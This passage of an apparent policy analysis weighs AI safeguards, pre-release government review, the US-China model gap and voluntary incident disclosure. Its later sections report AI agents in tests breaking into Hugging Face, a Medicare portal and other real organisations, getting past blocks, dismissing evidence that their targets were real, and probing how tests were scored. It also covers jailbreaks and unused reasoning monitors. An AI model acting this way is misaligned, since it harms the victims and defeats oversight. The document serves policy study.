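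As the filter gets stricter, it blocks more and more legitimate requests for each extra malicious one it stops. Suppose a new version catches 99.9% of the malicious requests but blocks 15% of the legitimate ones. It stops another 90 malicious requests and another 49,500 legitimate ones, or 550 false alarms for each extra malicious request stopped. A regulator who asked only how many attacks a safeguard misses would push developers towards this sort of filter without seeing how much legitimate use it blocks. Any legal test of safeguards should therefore measure false alarms as well.

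A false alarm in Fable is less disruptive than an outright refusal because the system sends the request to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. Opus 4.8 could find every vulnerability in Amazon's report, so for these tasks the switch may do little to hinder either honest engineers or criminals. The new classifier does more good if it also makes broader bypasses harder, but no public test has shown whether it does.

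### Trusted access

Trusted access can reduce false alarms and let the public version of a model be strict without blocking as much defensive work. In the illustration, moving half of the legitimate requests to an unfiltered service would halve the false alarms to 49,500. The public filter would still catch 9,900 malicious requests, provided no criminal passed the vetting.

Anthropic's version is Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 with 12 American technology and financial companies. About 40 more software companies soon joined. Most of the first partners make software that millions of others depend on, so one repair can protect many people. The roughly 150 organisations added in June each had to meet security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company also lets individual security professionals apply to use its public models without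 some of the cyber safeguards.

OpenAI has three levels of access. The public gets a model with the usual restrictions, approved defenders get one with looser filters, and GPT-5.5-Cyber is the top level, according to Machine Herald (2026). OpenAI introduced it in May, days after Sam Altman dismissed Anthropic's limited release of Mythos as "fear-based marketing".

Trusted access has helped some software makers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that after a month the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Mozilla may also have searched harder, so the change of model may not explain the whole increase.

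Progress has been much slower on open-source software, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 such projects by 22 May. It estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Someone has to confirm that each flaw is real before a maintainer writes a patch, and patching a serious flaw takes two weeks on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

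In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Bruce Schneier found the low number of repairs suspicious and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic has a good reason for secrecy, since publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, but the secrecy makes its claims hard to check.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), a later review by the security company VulnCheck, gives more support to the critics. It found that about five months after Glasswing began, Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 flaws as fixed, out of 26,153 that the company said it had found. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. Both figures are below 2% of the total, and fewer than one in ten findings had reached a maintainer. Claude had also overrated the danger. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious, compared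 with 51.3% for the maintainers.

These counts evidently leave out many of the partners' repairs to their own products, since Mozilla alone reported more than 202. Even so, they suggest that early access helps organisations with engineers ready to act on the results most, since another report is of little use to a volunteer who already has a hundred unread.

Most defenders are still outside these programmes. Glasswing had about 200 members in June, while the federal reporting rule for critical infrastructure will cover about 316,000 organisations. A rural hospital benefits indirectly when Mozilla or Cisco fixes a product it uses, but neither company will find a badly configured server on the hospital's own network. Foreign allies need the US government's approval as well as Anthropic's.

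Adding members also makes a leak more likely. Tom's Hardware reported that in April, unauthorised users gained access to Mythos using information from a data breach. The Washington Post reported that after the government approved a list of 111 organisations, Anthropic added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. According to Herrera and Nolan, the dispute damaged the government's trust in Anthropic before Fable came out. A larger programme would protect more targets, but it would need better vetting and monitoring than a handful of companies required.

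### GPT-5.6 and planned review

The June order is a poor guide to how a planned review would work. It came after release, with almost no warning, and applied to one company. Under the American AI Security Act, the National Security Agency would examine a model before businesses could depend on it. Users would have to wait for new models, but they would not suddenly lose one they already relied on.

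OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was a closer test. The company showed the model to the government for about a month before launching it on 26 June. At the government's request, it began with a preview for around 20 companies that officials had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reported that the administration wanted intelligence agencies to look for threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model.

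CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The public release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official told Mitchell that the government had neither required nor granted permission, and that the timing was up to the company.

In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this process permanent because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders, among others. Yet Altman later said OpenAI had made "many changes" after working with the administration and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The changes may have made the model safer, but it is impossible to tell without details. They are some evidence that government reviewers can find things a developer wants to fix.

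The GPT-5.6 case also shows that officials and a company can complete a review of this kind in weeks without withdrawing anything from the public. It is not evidence of how much harm a 60-day wait would do, because nobody measured how the 13 days affected defenders or attackers, and GPT-5.5 remained available throughout. A longer delay would matter more if the new model were much better than the old one, or if attackers were already using something as good as the new one.

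The June shutdown does offer some lessons for designing a planned review. A rule that depends on users' nationality becomes a ban on everyone if the developer cannot check nationality, so the law would have to give companies time to set up checks. Officials also need a standard for deciding when a bypass is serious. Stamos compared the order with the grounding of an aircraft, where the manufacturer knows which rule it has broken and what it must repair, but Anthropic had no such guidance.

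Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has since proposed a scale for rating a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Based on Anthropic's tests, the technique that led to the shutdown would score close to zero on added ability.

### When restriction helps on balance

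A restriction prevents more harm than it causes only if the restricted model gives attackers something they cannot easily get elsewhere. Cheap Chinese models were enough for most of the ARTEX campaigns, so this is more likely to be true of attacks on well-defended networks.

Defenders also have to be able to keep working in the meantime. The early months of Glasswing met this condition fairly well for large software makers, which had Mythos Preview while the public did not. The June order met it badly, because it took Mythos 5 from vetted defenders for two weeks over a problem with the safeguards on Fable, a separate product. The government could have restricted only Fable and let vetted American users keep Mythos 5, much as it did on 26 June.

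The length of a restriction should depend on what defenders can do in that time. Two extra weeks might let a browser maker fix hundreds of flaws, while an open-source volunteer could still be working on the first serious one. Once well-staffed organisations have fixed their software, a longer delay helps mainly if someone pays for the remaining work.

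## Foreign, open and stolen models, and competition with China

US rules on AI developers would not bind a company in Beijing that does no business in America. Opponents of such rules expect attackers to switch to foreign models and American companies to lose their lead while waiting for approval. Both objections are strong if Chinese models are only weeks behind the best American ones, but much weaker if they are a year behind.

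### How far behind Chinese and open-weight models are

Evaluators usually state the gap between Chinese and US models in months. They test a Chinese model and look up when the best US models first did equally well. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of six months. In hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of four months.

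Z.ai released a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August. CAISI's parent agency put it about four months behind leading US systems in hacking, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Epoch AI's estimate is longer, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The estimates may differ partly because Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, counted back from October, and a model falls further behind every month until a better one replaces it.

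| Evaluator | Model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Overall | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Overall | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI's parent agency | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Hacking | About 4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

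These figures are close to the longer record. Since 2023, Chinese models have been seven months behind US models on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

Bloomberg Intelligence measured a much smaller gap in October, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The best Chinese model, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, scored 81.1 on a test called LiveBench, only 3% below the best American model's 83.4. The gap had been 15% earlier in the year. But a test shows little difference between two models that can both answer most of the questions.

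Public tests can also overstate a model's ability if its developer has trained it on similar questions. On a well-known public test of software engineering, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Mythos Preview 90%. On a private one that CAISI wrote, they scored 42% and 80%.

The gap between American and Chinese models may now be widening. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, in Tom's Hardware, reported in November that it could reach nine months, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American developers have made their models harder to copy. On an index that combines many tests, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Recent estimates of the American lead range from about four to nine months.

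In hacking, the gap is widest on the hardest tasks. In July, CAISI and Britain's AISI tested whether Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could exploit 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. It never achieved the most serious result, running its own code on the target. The best US models did so on an average of 20 flaws, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Yet Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, in one of ten attempts, so it could already take over a small, poorly defended network.

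GLM-5.3 was much better at exploits. In Anthropic's tests it produced a working attack in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, The Straits Times reported. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the ability Anthropic had restricted in April had reached an open-weight model five months later. Anthropic gains if customers distrust its competitor Z.ai, but CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The newest American models are further ahead. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

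Nobody has published a comparable figure for biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than US models, but it did not check whether the answers were correct. On graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Mythos Preview 93%. Chinese models may therefore be closer to American ones in scientific knowledge than in hacking. But the graduate-level test does not measure whether a model could help someone plan laboratory work, which matters more for weapons.

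### Attackers and the models that US rules do not reach

Even if US rules completely stopped attackers from getting a dangerous ability from American models, attackers would get it from an open-weight model about four to seven months later. A review alone would delay them by only a month or two. The rest of the delay would have to come from better safeguards on the American model after its release, which would keep working until an open-weight model caught up.

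A developer's safeguards matter less once other people have the model's weights, because they can remove its refusal training fairly easily and run it where the developer cannot monitor them. Many attackers would not need to remove the training. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards.

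Open-weight models are also cheap to use. In AISI's tests, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

In an Epoch AI experiment, GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It identified the flaws from fixes that Mozilla had written but that had not yet reached users. No rule on future American models would prevent such attacks, but getting fixes to users faster would.

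If Congress banned Chinese open-weight models in the United States, defenders would lose a useful tool while criminals kept their copies. Hugging Face used one such model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Some foreign developers pay attention to the danger. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls because the model was so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic's results suggest that the delay achieved little.

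The objection is therefore right about attackers who need only what open-weight models can already do. It is much weaker for the hardest attacks, where American models are well ahead. It is also a reason for Congress to include American open-weight models in any review. Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, so the review would be the last chance to act.

### Distillation and theft

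Chinese developers can also catch up by distillation, training their own models on the answers of American ones. The resulting model is usually less capable than the original, but making it costs far less than discovering the same methods independently.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Similarity between two models' answers is weak evidence of distillation by itself, because the internet is full of text written by American models and any developer may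 train on it. Account records are better evidence, but only the American companies hold them. Several Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might also explain why Kimi K3 was weaker at exploits than at other tasks. American developers block most requests for exploits, so there would be few such answers to copy. If this is right, safeguards protect the American lead as well as the public. GLM-5.3's results a month later show that a developer can overcome this weakness.

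Developers try to stop distillation by looking for accounts with suspicious patterns of questions and by hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training. A company that blocks a distiller gains less if the distiller then switches to a competitor. A legal duty to check customers' identities and share warnings about fraudulent accounts would make switching harder.

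Theft of the weights is much worse than distillation, because the thief gets the whole model at once. There is less public evidence of it, however. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets to benefit China, but he had taken files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, not model weights. Still, Anthropic thinks a determined state could well get past the protections on its own model, Mythos 5.

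A security rule could require developers to encrypt weights, limit which employees can reach them and hire outsiders to try to steal them. It could also limit how fast data can leave the servers. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is about a terabyte. At a limit of 10 megabits a second, copying it would take more than nine days even if the thief had the whole connection, which would give security staff time to notice. This limit would not stop an employee from walking out with a disk, so a rule would need several measures.

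Companies already have a strong reason to protect their most valuable property, but they would not suffer the military and intelligence harm from a theft by China. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to report a theft to the government, but reporting would not prevent it.

Security also slows engineers down when they need permission to use a model. It can still help preserve the American lead. Suppose the lead is seven months and theft of a new model would wipe it out. Security that delayed the developer by two weeks would, on average, save more of the lead than it lost if it reduced the chance of theft by more than about seven percentage points. Opponents who worry most about China therefore have a good reason to support this kind of regulation. They also have a reason to examine how a government review would work, because every additional place that holds or can reach an unreleased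 model is another target for spies.

### What a 30-day or 60-day review would cost

METR estimated in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI models can complete was doubling every 3.6 months. It measures length by how long a skilled person would take, and its tasks mostly involve software. At that rate, a lead of *m* months lets American models complete tasks 2^(*m*/3.6) times as long as their rivals can, or about 3.8 times as long with a seven-month lead.

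Suppose a US developer could release each model the day it was finished but has to wait for a review, while Chinese developers improve at the same rate and don't have to wait. The US lead in released models would shrink as follows.

| Lead without review | After a 30-day review | After a 60-day review |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (tasks 2.2 times as long) | 3 months (1.8 times) | 2 months (1.5 times) |
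| 7 months (3.8 times) | 6 months (3.2 times) | 5 months (2.6 times) |
| 9 months (5.7 times) | 8 months (4.7 times) | 7 months (3.8 times) |

A 60-day review would therefore shorten a four-month lead by half and a nine-month lead by less than a quarter. The review alone would not let China overtake the United States in either case. Customers would notice the delay, though. According to METR, the best public models can now complete tasks that take a person up to 27 hours. If models had been released 60 days later, that figure would be about 18 hours today.

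Each model reaches the public two months late. If the company keeps developing its next model during the review, its lead shrinks by two months once, rather than with every release.

The delay is even shorter if the review runs alongside other work. Before release, a company has to test the finished model, prepare its computers for millions of users and train its filters. If this takes 45 days, a 30-day review adds no delay and a 60-day review adds 15 days, which would reduce a seven-month lead to six and a half months. Reviewers would need to see a nearly finished model at the start of that period, and the company would have to repeat some tests if it changed the model much afterwards.

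A rule that also stopped the company from using the model internally could reduce its lead much more. If a company built a new generation of models every six months and stopped all development for 60 days each time, its rival would gain two months per generation and erase a seven-month lead by the fourth.

Development would not stop completely, however, because engineers could keep using the previous model. If the new model would have made them 50% more productive, two months without it would set them back by one month of work at the old pace, or about 20 days at the new one. At that rate the lead would last more than ten generations. But as AI takes over more of the research, the delay would approach the full two months. Amodei's proposed waiting period is aimed at exactly this use of AI in research.

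The American AI Security Act is less of a threat to the US lead over China because it applies to the release of models, not their internal use. But internal use is also risky, because AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during companies' own tests in 2026.

If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, even delaying release would set the United States back less than the table suggests. They cannot query a model until the public can use it, so a later American release would also delay their work on a copy.

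Access to chips probably matters more to the American lead over China than weeks of review do. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. Smugglers have weakened US export controls on chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst who measured the 3% gap, doubts that the controls can preserve the American lead, because Chinese researchers are getting better at using domestic chips.

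The United States could also keep the best models and still lose customers. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the US bet on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper open models. A faster review would do little to prevent this, since customers are drawn to the open models mainly by their price.

### China's own rules

China already regulates AI more strictly than the United States in some respects. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules on content and data. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Since September 2025, providers have had to label material made by AI. The 2023 rules apply only to products that companies offer to the public in mainland China, so a developer can research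 a new model or use it internally without first passing the assessment.

On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for AI systems from development to use. An essay that month in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. These plans and warnings could still produce weak rules, but they make it harder to assume that China will develop AI without any limits.

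The existing rules have not obviously slowed Chinese developers. More than 1,100 large language models compete in the domestic market, The Business Times reported, so registration has not kept companies out. Most recent estimates also put Chinese models no further behind the frontier than their average since 2023. The effect of the rules is hard to separate from that of the chip shortage, and Chinese models might have been closer to the frontier without either.

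China's experience is a limited guide to the American bills because China's rules mainly cover the content of models' answers to the public. They did not prevent Z.ai and Moonshot from releasing models that helped with every exploit-building task in government tests. China has made fast progress with registration and content checks in place, but that does not show how much a serious review of hacking and weapons risks would slow development.

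### Military and intelligence use

In June 2026, Trump also issued a presidential memorandum on military and intelligence use of AI. The armed forces gain little from an advantage in AI if they cannot use the best models, so a rule that delayed those models could harm national security even if it protected the public.

The proposed reviews would probably not delay the armed forces much. The National Security Agency, which would examine models under the American AI Security Act, is part of the Defense Department, so a military agency would be among the first outside the company to use a new model. Other parts of the military might have to wait if the law counted delivery to them as a release, but Congress could exempt government customers by adding one sentence to the law. The armed forces also have to test a model and install it on classified networks before using it for sensitive work, and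 they could do much of this during the review.

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could have a larger effect, because it can also stop development and internal use. The Secretary of Commerce could let the military keep its access, but if the model had escaped its developer's control, the military would also have good reason to stop using it.

Some proposals would affect the military much more. The pause on all advanced AI development that Sanders and Casar propose would delay the models the armed forces expect to use in later years, even if current models were exempt.

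### A slowdown agreed with China

If the United States slows down alone, it uses up its lead. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies are ahead of authoritarian states, so he would widen the lead with export controls and measures against distillation.

Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and nobody gave a clear answer. Judging from US policy, Qian thinks the answer is "the larger, the better". If so, fear of China could be a reason to reject any rule that slows development, however large the lead became. An opponent of a 60-day review should be able to name a lead at which the review would be acceptable.

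An agreement with China could avoid this problem. If both countries slowed down by the same amount, the United States would keep its lead and both would have more time to make models safer. Both have a reason to agree, since a model that escapes human control could harm either country, and criminals with hacking tools attack both.

The main objection is that neither side could check whether the other was keeping its promise. A country can hide training more easily than a missile test, because a data centre training a banned model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Inspectors could count chips, measure electricity use and examine records of what the largest data centres were doing. But the smuggling through Malaysia suggests that a count of China's chips would miss some, and developers keep finding ways to do more with the same number of chips. A country that cheated for a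 few months could gain as much ground as the entire current lead.

China would object to a freeze at current levels because it would lock in America's advantage. Chinese leaders would probably want access to chips or some other concession in return for agreeing, which American officials who value the lead would be reluctant to give.

A narrower agreement would be much easier to check. The two governments could promise to test models for hacking and biological dangers before allowing anyone to publish the weights. Each could then download and test the models the other country's companies released. The agreement would not cover secret military models, but it would cover the open-weight models that criminals and terrorists are most likely to use. Chinese companies would have to accept limits on releasing open-weight models, a strategy that has won them customers around the world.

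The US government would also need power over American AI developers, because a president cannot credibly promise China that they will wait if the law lets each of them refuse. Binding domestic rules would therefore make an agreement more credible, though Congress could write them to take effect only if China accepted similar ones.

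## What companies have done without binding rules

The case for binding rules is weaker if AI companies already do what a good law would require. In 2026 they mostly decided for themselves how to contain models during tests, whom to tell when a model broke into someone else's computers, and what to publish afterwards. Several such break-ins became public that year, but companies also held back a dangerous model, and later a dangerous discovery, without being ordered to.

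### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face discovered the July intrusion itself. It told law enforcement and published a notice on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI did not know either. The next day, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to trace the attack to its own models. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public a day later.

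By then the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*). They had also copied some private test data into a public dataset.

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen unauthorised internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp its significance, and hacking tests resumed after repairs. OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for misconduct, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too generous, because OpenAI improved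 the software after studying the incident.

A legal duty to contain and monitor tests of capable hacking models would have been most likely to change the outcome. OpenAI already had the monitoring tool and only needed a reason to use it everywhere. A reporting duty might also have helped if it had covered the internet access in May, since an outsider could then have asked why testing was continuing.

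### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending as part of an internal test. When a portal for Medicare statistics blocked some of its requests, the agent got in anyway and read non-public files.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and texts released to Australia's parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, while reviewing old test records. OpenAI did not tell the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, when it emailed an address for public reports of security flaws. Staff first saw the email about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email, so the Australian government added to the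 delay.

OpenAI told the government it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. But the company could have sent a short warning first and the details later.

The harm was small. The portal held aggregate statistics, not patients' records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Still, the government's own systems had failed to detect the intrusion (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*), so Australia might never have found out about it if OpenAI had not searched its records.

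A reporting deadline would have helped in this case only if it had required OpenAI to tell the victim. If a US law had required a report only to a US agency, Australia would have had to wait for the US government to pass it on.

### Anthropic, Meta and a shared testing company

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations during three tests. The models had internet access, although Anthropic had told them they had none. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials stolen from a security company to extend the attack. An internal research model stopped when it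 identified its target as real.

Anthropic found these cases within a day of starting its search on 23 July, contacted the victims on 27 July and published an account on 30 July. In August it found a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed. The model in that case read one person's private information and stopped only when it ran out of computing budget, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case of similar severity.

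All four cases happened in tests that the security company Irregular had built for Anthropic. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left an internet connection open. Meta had the same problem. Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model broke into another company during an Irregular test and changed that company's internal systems. Meta confirmed the break-in after the press reported it. According to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*, Meta did not name the victim or identify the systems involved, so outsiders cannot judge the harm. Irregular said no issues remained unresolved.

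An independent check of the test environment would probably have found the open connection. Shared incident reports could also help, because one supplier's mistake can affect all its customers. If someone had noticed and reported the January break-in, Anthropic might have avoided the next three. But hiring outsiders does not guarantee that a test is safe. Irregular is an outside specialist, and Britain's AI Security Institute also reported an incident while testing Mythos 5.

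### How much a reporting deadline would have saved

A reporting law's deadline can start only once a company has reason to believe that something has gone wrong. In these cases, the companies usually took much longer to notice a break-in than to tell the victim.

| Break-in | Began | Developer noticed | Developer told the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 July | 19–20 July | 20 July |
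| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| First three Anthropic cases | April onwards | 24 July | From 27 July |
| Fourth Anthropic case | January | August | By September |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | Not public | Not public | Not public |

The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a loss of control over a model. If the Medicare breach had counted as a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 15 August, 26 days before it told Australia. But 54 days had passed before the company recorded the breach. The deadline would have made almost no difference to Hugging Face or to Anthropic's first three victims, because the developers told them within about three days of finding the problem. A law would do more good if it also required developers to monitor tests as they happen.

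Companies were less reliable about disclosing incidents to the public. Starting in mid-May, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding forum. OpenAI learned of the edits weeks before Reuters revealed them in September, and said it had not published the case because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had reached 12 more websites. An independent researcher also found that they had taken over two Hugging Face accounts in May and used them to probe the site. OpenAI had disclosed part of this activity, but the researcher thought the company could have prevented the July attack if it had caught the activity when it happened, according to Mint's *‘Jailbreak-like...’: AI's ‘unexpected’ behaviour mounts concerns, OpenAI's 'rogue agents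 probed' Hugging Face*.

On 16 September OpenAI published six more cases of AI misbehaviour and a framework for disclosing such cases. Any employee can now ask for an investigation and a public report, but technical staff decide whether to publish one, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI disclosed four more a month later, including two that it called critical but had not discovered or disclosed for months.

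The framework is an improvement, but OpenAI can change or abandon it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover events like these. California's reporting law was already in force when the events happened.

### What outside evaluators could see

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine what its agents had done. The researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 agent transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) shows that the agents were mainly trying to find out how a test was scored and already had its answers, although news reports had said they were looking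 for the answers.

The researchers said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. However, their investigation did not cover the warning signs in May or OpenAI's response after 13 July. It was therefore much better able to explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face than why OpenAI failed to stop them.

Anthropic agreed to a broader investigation of its own four cases. METR initially has eight weeks and can read transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins. It can also question employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. Extra time matters because first explanations can be wrong. In July, Anthropic mostly blamed operational mistakes and accepted that its models had believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models tended to dismiss considerable evidence that the targets were real.

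From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff to assess how fast the company was improving its models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving them on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with the research, but this figure was also very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

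METR also reviewed the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Faster development may bring dangerous new abilities sooner, so officials who relied on the public report could have thought those abilities were further off than they were.

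Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged the problem but said publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk giving others "a roadmap" to go faster. That is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but not against showing it to a government auditor bound to secrecy.

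On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its own safety threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this conclusion on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones.

Anthropic deserves some credit for giving access to METR, which had judged in May that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Google, Meta and OpenAI have also given METR access, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But all four companies could have refused. Companies will also choose their own outside auditors under the September accord. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to show their verifiers unredacted records.

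Voluntary disclosure can also make the more open company look worse. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases taken from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI post. The difference probably reflects how much each company publishes more than how its models behave. If every developer had to report the same kinds of event, a company would have less to lose by being candid.

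### Restraint without an order

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview is good evidence that a company can act responsibly without a law. In April, the company decided that the model's hacking ability had advanced too far for general release and limited it to Project Glasswing. The public waited about two months for a model of the same class, Fable 5, roughly as long as the longest review under the American AI Security Act, but defenders could use Mythos Preview in the meantime.

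However, Anthropic could not make its competitors wait, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 at about the same time. Anthropic also did not fully secure its own model, which was accessed without authorisation in April. A law could have set the same conditions for both companies and required better protection of the restricted model.

OpenAI also showed some restraint after the Hugging Face breach by pausing some training to strengthen its security. In late August, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) was still on hold. OpenAI said the security work had significantly delayed its research. No regulator had ordered the pause, but it came only after the company's agents had attacked someone else.

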